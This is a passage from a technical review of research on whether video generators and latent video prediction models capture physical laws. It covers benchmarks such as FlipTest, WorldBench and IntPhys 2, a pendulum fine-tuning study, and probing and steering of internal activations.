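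People have limits as judges too, since few viewers would notice a ball falling a fifth too slowly. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, avoid judges altogether by measuring physical constants in the generated clips. They film objects moving at a fixed distance from the camera, with a checkerboard behind them to convert pixels into metres. A curve fitted to an object's positions then gives its acceleration. For a block sliding down a ramp at angle $\theta$ with acceleration $a$, the coefficient of friction is

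$$\mu = \frac{g\sin\theta - a}{g\cos\theta}$$

For example, a block that accelerates down a 30° ramp at 2 m/s² has a coefficient of friction of 0.34. For freely falling objects in real recordings, the method gives an acceleration of 9.78 m/s², compared with the true value of 9.81 m/s².

In the generated clips, objects mostly moved along believable paths but at the wrong rate. Falling objects in NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 clips accelerated at an average of 10.5 m/s² when the model continued simulated falls and 4.8 m/s² when it continued real ones, with wide variation in both. On the simulated falls, Kling 3.0 averaged 5.8 m/s² and Wan 2.2 only 1.2 m/s². Slow motion might account for some of this in generators that start from a single picture, because a correct fall shown at half speed has a quarter of the acceleration. That explanation is weaker for Cosmos, because its input already shows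 the object moving.

Upadhyay and colleagues also dropped a steel ball through glycerine, corn syrup and honey. Their honey was over ten times as viscous as their glycerine, but the generators ranked the liquids by viscosity little better than chance. They did better on friction when two surfaces differed greatly, such as rubber and plastic. In the generated videos, unusual materials tended to behave like average ones. These results fit the view that generators copy how motion looks. Every falling object traces a similar path, so the path is easy to learn from footage, but the rate of fall depends on the scale of the scene, the playback speed and the material.

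### Teaching six generators to swing a lamp

The generators had no extra training for these tests, so they may have failed partly because nobody had shown them what the tests required. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) fine-tuned six pretrained generators on one physical system and then measured how much of its mechanics they reproduced.

Li and colleagues simulated a lamp hanging on a rigid rod from a ceiling shaken by an earthquake. They made 5,206 training clips from 91 earthquake records and 15 buildings, with eight lamp shapes and five lengths. They trained small modules added to the video generators and left the original networks unchanged. The training error was the standard one for noise removal, with extra weight on the foreground and no physics term. Each generator receives an opening frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp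 hidden, and the ceiling's movement as numbers. It produces 12 seconds of video in two-second pieces, starting each piece from the last two seconds of its own output.

Before this training, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and in most cases they couldn't keep the object's shape. The study therefore shows what generators can learn from thousands of examples of a system, but not that they had already learned from ordinary video how pendulums move.

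The lamp's angle from the vertical, $\theta$, obeys

$$\ddot\theta + 2\zeta\omega\dot\theta + \omega^2\sin\theta = -\frac{\ddot u}{L}\cos\theta$$

$\ddot u$ is the sideways acceleration of the ceiling and $L$ is the lamp's effective length. The lamp's natural frequency $\omega$ is given by $\omega^2 = g/L$, and $\zeta = 0.005$ adds slight damping. The left side describes a lamp swinging on its own, and the right side is the push from the ceiling. Li and colleagues tested three consequences of this equation and of the rod being rigid, each less visible in the training clips than the one before.

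For small swings, $\sin\theta$ is almost the same as $\theta$. The lamp then follows slow shaking, swings widely when the shaking matches its natural rhythm (resonance), and stays mostly still when the shaking is much faster. All six generators reproduced this behavior, and their responses at resonance were within 6% of the correct one.

A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so a lamp that moves sideways by $x$ on a rod of length $D$ must rise by $D-\sqrt{D^2-x^2}$. On a one-metre rod, a lamp that moves half a metre sideways rises about 13 centimetres. The ceiling moves only horizontally, so the generator has to produce the rise itself. Five generators did, but SANA strayed too far from the circle on wide swings.

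**Softening.** Gravity pulls the lamp back in proportion to $\sin\theta$, which grows more slowly than $\theta$. At 10° the pull is 0.5% weaker than a pull proportional to the angle would be, and at 60° it is 17% weaker, so a wide swing takes longer. With the starting angle $\theta_0$ in radians and $T_n$ the period of a tiny swing, the period without damping is

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \frac{11\,\theta_0^4}{3072} + \dots\right)$$

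The bracket is 1.002 at 10° (0.175 radians) and 1.073 at 60° (1.047 radians), so the period is about 7.1% longer at 60°. This effect accounts for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training clips and comes mostly from the 1% of two-second windows in which the lamp swings past 45°.

To test for softening, Li and colleagues released the lamp from various angles under a motionless ceiling, so that shaking could not determine the period. They did this once after two seconds of correct motion and once from a single frame.

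| Generator | Average sideways error | Resonance | Arc | Softening after 2 s of motion | Softening from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 18.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | In 3 of 4 random seeds |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 22.3 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helios | 24.3 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 24.9 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kandinsky World Model 1.0 | 25.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
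| SANA-Video 2.0 | 62.0 mm | Yes | No | No | No |

Li and colleagues tested whether the generator was copying the period from the two seconds of correct swinging it was given. They replaced those two seconds with a false swing that ended in the same frame but whose period did not depend on its width. If the generator had been copying, the softening (the longer period of wider swings) would have disappeared. Instead, it shrank only a little, and the difference faded within six seconds.

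A pendulum's future motion depends on its velocity as well as its position, but a still picture shows only its position. A generator given one frame has to treat the lamp as at rest, in a pose from which no training clip began. From a single frame, HunyuanVideo and Helios failed to make the lamp swing in every release from 60°, though both handled that angle correctly when given two seconds of motion. A generator can therefore produce a wrong video even if it reproduces the law well from the right starting state. This is a reason to be careful with WorldBench's results for generators given one picture, and to probe models' internal states as well as their videos.

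Li and colleagues also found behaviour that nearest-case copying would not produce. The training lamps were between 0.81 and 1.51 metres long. For lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, Wan generated swings whose period matched a length within about 6% of the true one, although the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away. When the researchers supplied a false length as a number, the generators still based the period on the picture. When two or three unfamiliar objects hung in one scene, each swung at its own rate, even though every training clip showed only one object.

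Changing the earthquake halfway through a clip is an intervention in the causal sense. Li and colleagues halved, switched or stopped the shaking in 63 such tests. The lamp in Wan's videos responded accurately in 60 of them. Four other generators were accurate in between 53 and 63, and SANA in 27. The training clips were better suited to learning this than ordinary footage of people at work. A lamp has no influence on an earthquake, and the generators received the whole of the ceiling's movement, so no hidden common cause could distort what they learned.

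To see what the earlier training on ordinary video contributed, Li and colleagues trained two models on the lamp clips without a pretrained generator. On familiar kinds of cases, these models' error was only about half of Wan's, and they reproduced the softening after two seconds of motion. But when they started from a single frame at 45° or more, the lamp lost its shape, and three objects in one scene merged into one. The softening can therefore be learned from the lamp clips alone, while pretraining added the ability to carry the motion over to new poses and scenes. Wan could even animate a photograph of a real lamp, and the lamp swung at close to the right rate.

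These results all come from low-resolution clips, most of which show a lamp from the side against a black background. Even so, the benchmark scores describe generators without special training, so a developer with a few thousand clips of one system may get far more accurate physics from a generator than its general score suggests, without writing any equations.

Impacts were an exception. Li and colleagues trained one version of Wan on the lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on a shaking floor. The block lifted off at the right time, and wider rocking took longer, as it should. But when the block struck the floor, its rotation slowed by only 31% of the correct amount. The researchers suggest that this may be because an impact is over almost at once, while softening acts throughout every swing. PhyGround's raters also gave collisions some of their lowest marks, and most manual work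 consists of things touching each other.

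## Do video models notice the detail that decides what happens next?

A box near the edge of a table stays put if its centre of mass is over the table and falls if it isn't. A few millimetres can separate the two cases. A video generator could therefore produce a convincing fall without using the box's position at all, and a benchmark that scores one video at a time would not detect this. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, FlipTest, that compares two videos instead.

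### Two nearly identical pictures

FlipTest uses minimal pairs, each made of two opening pictures that differ in one quantity and lead to opposite outcomes. If $m$ measures how far a scene is past its tipping point, the event happens when $m > 0$. The two pictures in a simulated pair have $m = -\delta$ and $m = +\delta$. In one pair, a 20 cm cube has its centre of mass 2.9 cm inside the edge of a desk in the first picture and 2.9 cm beyond it in the second. Other pairs show a ball slightly wider or narrower than a pipe, or a seesaw with one block nearer to or farther from the pivot. FlipTest has 150 simulated pairs covering 10 tasks and 150 realistic pairs covering another 15.

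Each generator produces one video from one picture and a written request that names both possible outcomes. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then classify what the video shows without being given the right answer. A video counts as correct only if both judges report the right outcome, and a pair counts as solved only if both of its videos are correct.

Random guessing gets each video right half the time, so it solves 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs. A generator that always shows the same outcome gets one picture in every pair wrong, so it solves 0%. In general, a generator that ignores the picture and shows the event with probability $p$ solves a share $p(1-p)$ of the pairs. This share is at most 25%, and it falls to 9% when $p$ is 0.9.

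Of the 11 models tested, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 did best, solving 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, for an average of 18.3%. No model solved more of the simulated pairs, and none solved any of the simulated box pairs, even though the prompt for that task included a statement that the outcome depended on how far the box overhung.

These scores are mostly due to models showing the same outcome twice in a pair, not to strict judging. The judges gave clear verdicts on 112 of Gemini Omni's 150 simulated pairs. Of those, the model showed the same outcome twice in 100, solved 8, and got 4 exactly backwards. Across all 11 models, the two outcomes were the same in 89% of the clearly judged simulated pairs and 72% of the realistic ones.

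However, the comparison with random guessing hides a difference between the realistic and simulated pairs. The models showed two different outcomes in about 360 of the clearly judged realistic pairs, and both outcomes were right in 307 of them. So when the models responded to the difference between the realistic pictures, they were usually right, but they responded too rarely. In the simulated pairs, they got 60 right and 42 backwards, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

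Luo and colleagues suggest that realistic pictures contain familiar cues, such as a ring that is plainly wider than its post. The realistic set also needs some caution because only 59 of its 300 pictures come from filmed events with a known outcome. The other 241 are edited photographs or staged synthetic images, and the researchers set the right answer through the edit instead of observing it. Some of these pairs also differ by much more than a few millimetres, such as a paintbrush with or without paint, so the simulated pairs are a better test of close calls.

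### Reacting to the right change

A model could also pass some pairs by changing its prediction whenever anything in the picture changes. To check for this, Luo and colleagues made groups of four pictures at $-3\delta$, $-\delta$, $+\delta$ and $+3\delta$. The three steps between neighbouring pictures are equally large, but only the middle one crosses the tipping point. The score is how often the predicted outcome changed on the middle step minus how often it changed on the outer steps. A model that tracks the scene should score well above zero.

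All 11 video models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and none of the scores was distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model (VLM), answered in text from the same pictures. Its answer changed on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones, for a score of +0.46.

The strictest test uses 30 pictures that span the tipping point ($m = 0$), most of them close to it. The share of videos that show the event should jump from 0 to 1 at that point. For the three video models tested this way, the share differed by at most 0.06 between the two sides. Each model had one usual outcome per task and kept to it even for the pictures farthest from the tipping point. For two VLMs, the difference was about 0.6, although they started predicting the event too early.

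### Reading, predicting and drawing

To produce the right video, a generator has to read the state of the scene, predict what happens next and draw the result. Luo and colleagues tried to find which of these stages is weak by testing systems that skip a stage or carry it out explicitly.

| System | Realistic pairs solved | Simulated pairs solved | Sweep pictures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best video model | 31.3% | 5.3% | About 50% |
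| Same model, told the outcome | 86.7% | 60.7% | Not tested |
| VLM answering directly | 87.3% | Not tested | 74.2% |
| Agent that measures the picture | 93.3% | Not tested | Over 99% |
| Agent that measures, then simulates | Over 91% | Not tested | 98% |

When the request stated the correct outcome, Gemini Omni's average rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. Only one judge scored these videos, but this makes little difference, because using that judge alone would have changed the model's original score on realistic pairs only from 31.3% to 34.7%. So the model can usually generate either outcome, but it rarely generates the right one without being told.

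The VLM in the table, Gemini 4 Argon, doesn't have to draw anything. Its mistakes were concentrated near the tipping point, where it was right about only 38% of the sweep pictures. On the ramp task, it wrongly predicted that 42 stationary blocks would slide. The measuring agent used the same VLM to write and run programs that measured the picture, and made only three mistakes in 480 sweep pictures. It took about ten minutes per picture, mostly for measuring. Adding a physics simulation changed only 4 of 761 answers.

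The picture therefore contains the deciding information, and the physics is easy once someone has measured it. Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state and secondarily at drawing. Their evidence about reading is indirect. A generator that is told the outcome no longer has to read the state or predict what happens, so the improvement can't show which of those steps had failed. The agent's results show that prediction is easy for a language model that can state the rule about centres of mass, but a video generator might detect the overhang without having learned what it causes. FlipTest does establish that the deciding detail has little or no effect on the simulated videos.

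The researchers also acknowledge that the benchmark mostly covers rigid objects, gives the model a single opening image, and changes one deciding factor at a time, while real scenes often combine several. One of the judges matched human labels on only 79% of a sample of 600 videos, but errors of that size could not produce the gap between 31% and 93%.

The comparison also matters for uplift, because someone who wants to know whether a stack will stand gets a much better answer from a general VLM than from a video generator.

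### Playing videos backwards

FlipTest can only detect what a model puts into its videos. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) test a model's expectations without having it generate anything. They took 1,232 real clips and made a reversed copy of each. They added the same noise to both versions and measured how well each of 13 open video generators predicted that noise. A larger error roughly means the model assigns the clip a lower probability. A model that has learned that vases shatter and don't reassemble should therefore make a larger error when a clip of a vase shattering is reversed.

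The first of their two measures, the Reverse Surprise Index (RSI), is the share of clips for which the reversed version gives the larger error. Guessing would score 50%. But a reversed clip can look odd without any cause and effect in it, as when a car drives backwards. The researchers therefore had a VLM separate clips with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, from clips without one. The second measure, the Causality Cognition Index (CCI), is the difference between the two groups:

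$$\text{CCI} = \text{RSI}_{\text{causal}} - \text{RSI}_{\text{non-causal}}$$

The best RSI was 58.9%, from LTX-Video-2B, compared with 79.1% for people. That model's CCI was slightly negative, so reversing clips with a visible cause made no more difference to it than reversing clips without one. The best CCI was 5.9 percentage points, from Wan2.1-14B, compared with 8.7 for people. Those CCIs make the model look closer to people than it is, because its RSI was 54.8% on causal clips and 48.9% on the others, while people scored 85.1% and 76.4%.

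Several models had a CCI reliably above zero, which Xie and colleagues describe as preliminary causal perception, though they note that they are not testing interventions. Shards rarely fly together in recorded footage, so a model can assign that sequence a low probability just by learning what usually follows what. Such knowledge is association, the first rung of Pearl's ladder, and doesn't include what would have happened if someone had moved the vase.

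Xie and colleagues also report that causal sensitivity grows with scale. Their overall ranking of models correlates with the number of parameters (0.66, where 1 means identical order) and with release date (0.46). FlipTest's results seem to conflict with this. The much larger Cosmos3-Super averaged only 13.7%, compared with 10.7% for Cosmos3-Nano, and extra training in reasoning did not improve Wan2.2.

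The results conflict less than they seem to, because the overall ranking combines both indices, and the CCI alone does not rise consistently with model size. It rose from 0.9 to 5.1 between the 2- and 5-billion-parameter versions of CogVideoX, but only from 5.4 to 5.9 between Wan2.1's 1.3- and 14-billion versions, and it fell from −0.2 to −4.3 between LTX-Video's 2- and 13-billion versions. FlipTest also requires more precision than the other test. A model that has learned roughly how vases break can assign a low probability to a vase reassembling itself, but to pass FlipTest it has to distinguish scenes that differ by centimetres or less. Larger models could therefore improve at the first task without improving at the second.

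### Changing numbers, chains of events and camera angles

In FlipTest the deciding quantity is visible in the picture. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also state physical quantities such as gravity, friction and speed in the written request. In one simulated scene, a sliding book hits a can and tips it onto a shelf only if the book is moving fast enough. They tested ten generators on 51 pairs of conditions with opposite outcomes. When the request described the expected outcome, the best generator got both outcomes right in 30.7% or 42.1% of the cases that the automatic judge could decide, depending on the wording. Without that description, scores ranged from 0 to 12.0%.

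Their results also show why pairs are a better test than single videos. MiniMax-H3 was correct on about two thirds of individual conditions near a change of outcome, but it got both members of a pair right at most 23.1% of the time. When the request specified the Moon's gravity (1.62 m/s²), one of its videos matched a gravity of 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than the Earth's.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, study chain reactions, in which one collision sets off the next. They gave nine generators the opening picture of each of 50 simulated scenes and varied how much of the chain the request described. Describing the whole chain raised the average score on questions about which events happened from 0.19 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect. The score on a stricter measure, whether motion occurs in the right place at the right time, rose only from 0.043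 to 0.067. The best generator in FlipTest can usually draw a single event when told the outcome (73.7%), but long chains remain difficult even with a full description.

The researchers also made 2,832 altered versions of these scenes by removing, moving, resizing or changing the mass of one object. In the 225 altered scenes used for testing, the generators rarely made the changes in motion that should have followed. They also often failed to preserve motion that the alteration shouldn't have affected. An audit of 90 videos from the unaltered scenes found that 84.4% first went wrong at a level more basic than cause and effect, because objects did not stay consistent or an expected event never happened.

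The opposite test is to change things that should not matter. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) simulates an object that falls off an edge, hits another object or rolls behind one, then changes the camera angle, the setting, the type of object or its appearance. A new camera angle leaves the physics the same, but it considerably changed the quality of every model's videos. Changing the object's appearance had the least effect. The best model, MiniMax-H3, passed all the quality checks in only 36% of its videos.

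CRONOS measures whether quality stays constant, not whether the outcome does, so a generator that failed equally badly from every angle would count as consistent. Like FlipTest, CRONOS found no benefit from size alone. When both received five opening frames, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 passed 14% of the time and the 2-billion version passed 23%, though this is a single comparison.

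### Fifty futures from one picture

FlipTest uses one video per picture, so it can't distinguish a generator that always makes the box fall from one that does so nine times out of ten. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, ran each of 50 scenes 50 times on 11 generators. In half of the scenes, such as a coin toss, the correct probabilities are known. The researchers compared the share $p(y)$ of videos showing each outcome with its correct probability $q(y)$:

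$$\text{distance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

A generator that shows heads in 70% of its coin tosses has a distance of 0.20. The average across the 11 generators was 0.31, and the best, Cosmos 3 Super, scored 0.205. A perfect generator sampled the same number of times would almost always average below 0.092. Each coin toss can therefore look plausible even when the outcomes as a whole are heavily skewed. This skew would also produce FlipTest scores below 25%, because $p(1-p)$ reaches 25% only when $p$ is 50%.

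Pu and colleagues then tested whether training could correct the skew. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and a pencil leaning left should always fall left. They trained five versions of Wan2.2, each on a set of falling-pencil clips with a different share of left falls. When 80% of the clips showed left falls, the leaning pencil always fell left, but so did the upright one in nearly every video. When the share was 20%, the leaning pencil fell left only half the time. No mixture got both scenes right. Changing the mixture mostly shifted the general tendency to fall left, but getting both scenes right required a stronger link between the lean and the fall.

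VLMs did not do better on PAWBench, where the five tested had average distances between 0.35 and 0.42. Their advantage in FlipTest therefore seems limited to scenes where a visible detail decides the outcome. PAWBench records only how a scene ends, so it provides little evidence of whether the motion before that was right.

### A correct law applied to the wrong state

A generator that has learned a perfect rule will still predict the wrong future if it applies the rule to the wrong state. These failures therefore may not contradict the swinging lamp result, where five of six generators reproduced a subtle law of pendulum motion after training on that one system.

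In the lamp study, most of the generators needed two seconds of motion to follow the law. As each generator built up a longer video, Li, Wang and colleagues kept replacing its previous two seconds of output with true footage, which removed 61 to 76% of the later error in the lamp's sideways position. When they froze the true footage, so that it showed the lamp's position but not its motion, the errors grew about tenfold.

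The researchers also hung the lamp 75 cm to one side, although it had been in the centre of every training clip. Training had biased four of the six generators towards the usual position, and they placed the lamp too close to the centre, typically by between 7.5 and 29 cm.

A pull of this kind could explain FlipTest's results better than random misreading could. Suppose a generator had a perfect rule for when boxes fall, but its estimate of each box's position was off by a random amount. If these errors were normally distributed, with a standard deviation twice the box's distance from the tipping point, the generator would still solve 48% of the pairs. Larger errors would bring its score closer to 25%, but never below it. To score 5%, it has to favour one outcome consistently, as it would if it treated every box as being in the usual place.

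This remains a hypothesis, because a generator that had no rule and always drew the usual outcome would get the same score. The missing velocity that caused the lamp generators' errors can't explain FlipTest's results for boxes and stacks, because those objects start at rest.

Other results also suggest that video models are weak at capturing the state of a scene. *Apple-$\pi$* (2026) reports that they do better when a single physical law governs a scene than when the result of one law becomes the starting point for the next. In CRONOS, giving the smaller Cosmos2.5 five opening frames instead of one raised its success rate from 12% to 23%.

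Targeted training helps somewhat. Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on simulated videos with known gravity, friction and speed, and its errors in these quantities fell even for types of interaction left out of training. Luo and colleagues suggest using minimal pairs as training data but haven't tried it.

Tests that start from one picture may underestimate what the same network can do in a robot. A robot's camera keeps supplying real frames to controllers such as DreamZero, and these frames correct some errors in the model's estimate of the current state. But new frames won't help if the model doesn't use the detail that decides what happens next, even when every frame shows it.

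## Do the models' internal states hold physical knowledge that their videos do not show?

A failure on FlipTest can't show whether a video generator never learned when boxes fall or just misread the picture. Latent prediction models such as V-JEPA 2 produce no video to judge. Researchers therefore measure the size of a model's prediction errors when something impossible happens. They also train a small separate program, called a probe, to read a physical quantity from the network's internal activity.

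### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists show infants two nearly identical scenes, one of them impossible, and time how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this idea to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. In one kind of test, a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. From the first few frames, the model predicts a summary $\hat z$ of the rest, and its distance from the summary $z$ of the real frames counts as surprise:

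$$\text{surprise} = \lVert \hat z - z \rVert_1$$

The model gets a pair right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing scores 50%. Without any training on the task, V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes. It scored 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two VLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. The VLMs had a different task, though, because the researchers had to ask them in words which clip was impossible.

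V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects persist, keep their shape and need support. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions and solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training footage, or that a model may have to act on objects to learn about them.

The kind of footage also mattered. A version trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos scored above 70% on every IntPhys property, but one trained on about 200,000 short clips of simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored close to chance. Training on footage of people handling things therefore doesn't guarantee even this basic knowledge.

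Garrido and colleagues chose the number of opening frames that gave each model its best score on each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for all of GRASP, and the original V-JEPA scored 50.7%, down from 66%. A difference in model size could explain part of the drop, but the score clearly depends on how the test is run.

### A harder version of the test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more realistic set of 1,416 clips in which obstacles or camera movements temporarily hide objects. Each scene has four clips. In one scene, a ball either rolls straight down a path or turns aside, and a brick either is or isn't in its way. The ball can roll straight on only if there is no brick, so neither the ball's motion nor the brick alone is enough to determine whether a clip is possible.

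| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, a pixel predictor | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a VLM | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | Not reported | 96.4% |

Most of the models' scores are close to chance, even though each is the best from several settings. Memory may be part of the reason, because IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer and V-JEPA models usually process only a few seconds at a time. The VLMs are also several generations old. Cosmos-4B predicts a compressed form of the picture designed for reconstruction, yet it scored 85.4% on the first IntPhys. This complicates the earlier conclusion that models need to predict learned summaries to do well.

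### What prediction error responds to

A large prediction error can also mean that a clip is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with a simulated sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In half of the clips it stops at platform height, and in the other half it keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only over the gap.

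V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether over the gap or the platform, so its answer was right for the gap but wrong for the platform. Hristov and colleagues also used other scenes to set an error cutoff for calling a clip impossible, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips. In a separate experiment with a smaller V-JEPA 2, replacing a clip with one frozen frame raised the error, though nothing impossible happens in a still picture. For a similar reason, YoCausal's surprise measure for video generators needed a comparison group of clips without visible causes.

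A model's higher prediction error on an impossible clip may also come from a part of the picture other than the violation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked where and when each violation became visible. The paper tested a small V-JEPA model partway through training on head-camera video from young children. Comparing error across whole clips gave a different result from comparing it at the marked location on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of the 66 pairs that the model got right overall, its error at the violation was higher for the possible clip. By the end of training, the two comparisons agreed on about 89% of pairs, so this problem varies even within one model's training.

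### Reading physics with a probe

To build a probe for speed, researchers play clips with known speeds to the network and record a list of numbers $h$ from one of its layers. They leave the network unchanged and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat q = w \cdot h + b$$

comes close to the true speed $q$. They then test the formula on new clips. The usual score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect readings and 0 for readings no better than always guessing the average.

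Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the pixel-predicting VideoMAE-v2. In V-JEPA 2, probes that classified IntPhys clips as physically possible or impossible performed near chance in the early layers, but their accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95% about a third of the way through the network. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. In clips of a single moving ball, probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the first layers, but could reliably read its direction of motion only from the one-third point.

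The parts of V-JEPA 2's activity that held information about the ball's direction and the parts that held information about whether its path was possible overlapped no more than random parts would. A physics engine would use the direction to work out whether the path was possible. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the models build separate representations for separate tasks. If so, physical knowledge that helps with one task may not carry over to another.

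The result also depends on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) used both simple probes and more powerful ones that can relate different moments in a clip. On IntPhys 2, a scene counted as correct only if both physically possible clips ranked above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. VideoMAE got 31.4% of scenes right with a simple probe and 73.9% with a powerful one. The powerful probe may have found information that the simple one missed, or it may have learned to work out some of the physics itself.

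Even a simple probe shows only that a model's activity contains some information, not how the model uses it. For example, a probe might read the overhang of FlipTest's box perfectly from a generator's activity when the generator uses the overhang only to draw the box, not to determine whether the box falls.

### Do generators know more than they show?

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed the video generators Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They added noise to simulated clips and recorded each network's activity as it tried to remove the noise. Probes predicted the strength of gravity from the activity for one short slice of a clip with an $R^2$ between 0.41 and 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 from the compressed video of that slice. The networks must have combined information from several moments, because a single picture doesn't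 show how fast something is accelerating.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, arguing that generators "know more than they show". They ran the generation process backwards from existing clips and probed the network as it ran. Probes on a small version of Wan separated possible from impossible clips with 81.3% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generator takes as input scored 50%. However, the generator had received the complete clip, including any impossible event, and recognizing that something went wrong is easier than predicting what should happen next.

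In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) disputes that such results show hidden knowledge. At every step, a generator's output implies an estimate of the finished clip. For the training method described at the start of this report, the estimate is $x_t - t\,v$, where the network computes $v$ from its internal activity. If a probe reads gravity better from the activity than from the estimate, the estimate may still contain the same information about gravity in a form that is harder to read.

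Ghorbani tested this on generators that produce human movement as a set of moving joints, which makes the physics easy to calculate. With equally well-tuned probes, adding the internal activity to the estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01. The exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where one model's activity added about 0.08 to $R^2$ early in generation, but this advantage faded as the estimate improved.

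Ghorbani also tested the compressed video from which Esmati and colleagues' probes could read nothing. After one fixed calculation of how much each area changes from frame to frame, a simple probe picked out the impossible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs. The input therefore already contained the information. The result also suggests that a probe can pass much of IntPhys by detecting unusual changes in the picture, without knowledge of solid objects. Results from moving joints may not carry over to video generators, but a successful probe is no longer enough evidence that generators hold physical knowledge their videos do not show.

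### Changing the activity

Researchers can test whether a model uses the internal activity that seems to represent a quantity by changing that activity. If the model's output changes to match, the model was using it. What this result shows depends on what the researchers count as output.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, added a probe's own weights to the activity of VideoMAE, and the verdict flipped between "possible" and "impossible". But the verdict came from the probe. Adding $\alpha$ times the weights, scaled to length 1, gives

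$$w \cdot \left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

The probe's score has to rise by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ whatever role the activity plays in VideoMAE, so this experiment provides little evidence about how the model itself behaves.

Joseph and colleagues tried to make V-JEPA 2's internal activity represent a ball moving at 90°, whatever its real direction, and checked the result with a second probe trained on different clips. Using one probe's weights to make the change had little effect, but combining 20 probes reduced the second probe's average distance from the target from 82.9° to 11.9°. In the layers about a third of the way through the model, they also stopped each part of a clip from drawing on nearby moments. Accuracy on IntPhys, again measured with a probe, fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at classifying ordinary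 photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. These layers help to build the physical information, but neither experiment tested whether V-JEPA 2's own predictions changed.

Kneifl and colleagues measured the generated video after changing the network's activity. They took cases in which a ball would have rolled left and pushed the activity towards "right" early in generation. In all three generators, this made the ball roll right more often than a written request did. The written request worked in 30% of cases for Wan and in 4% or fewer for the other two. Pushing the activity towards "left" never made the ball roll right. The activity that the probe reads therefore helps to determine the motion in the video.

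This is the best evidence here that a generator uses what a probe finds, but it covers only direction, and attempts to steer other physical quantities failed. The direction also depended on the random starting noise, so the intervention changed something the scene did not determine. To show that the generator uses a physical law, researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of a ball's mass, for example, and see a later collision change correctly. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that their probes read physical states and don't test the laws that connect them.

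Esmati and colleagues found that the layers where probes work best need not be the most influential. In the small Wan model, probes worked best at block 22 of 30, but adding noise had the largest effect around blocks 3 to 5. They describe their results overall as correlational.

### What a bad video can tell us

A bad video is weak evidence that a model lacks physical knowledge, because a model with that knowledge can still fail a test by misreading the scene or drawing it badly. The more likely such failures are, the weaker the evidence. If nine in ten models with the knowledge would fail for these reasons, and every model without it would fail, then a failure lowers the odds that a model has the knowledge by only a tenth.

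Further training can reveal abilities that a model's earlier videos did not show, but it can also teach new ones, so success afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. In the swinging-lamp study, for example, models without any earlier video training also learned the pendulum's behaviour from the lamp clips. Joseph and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they trained new predictors on each layer of V-JEPA 2. The middle layers gave the best results on IntPhys, which suggests that they hold useful information that the final layers partly lose. But a predictor trained on the first layer also did well, probably because the predictor itself learned much of the physics.

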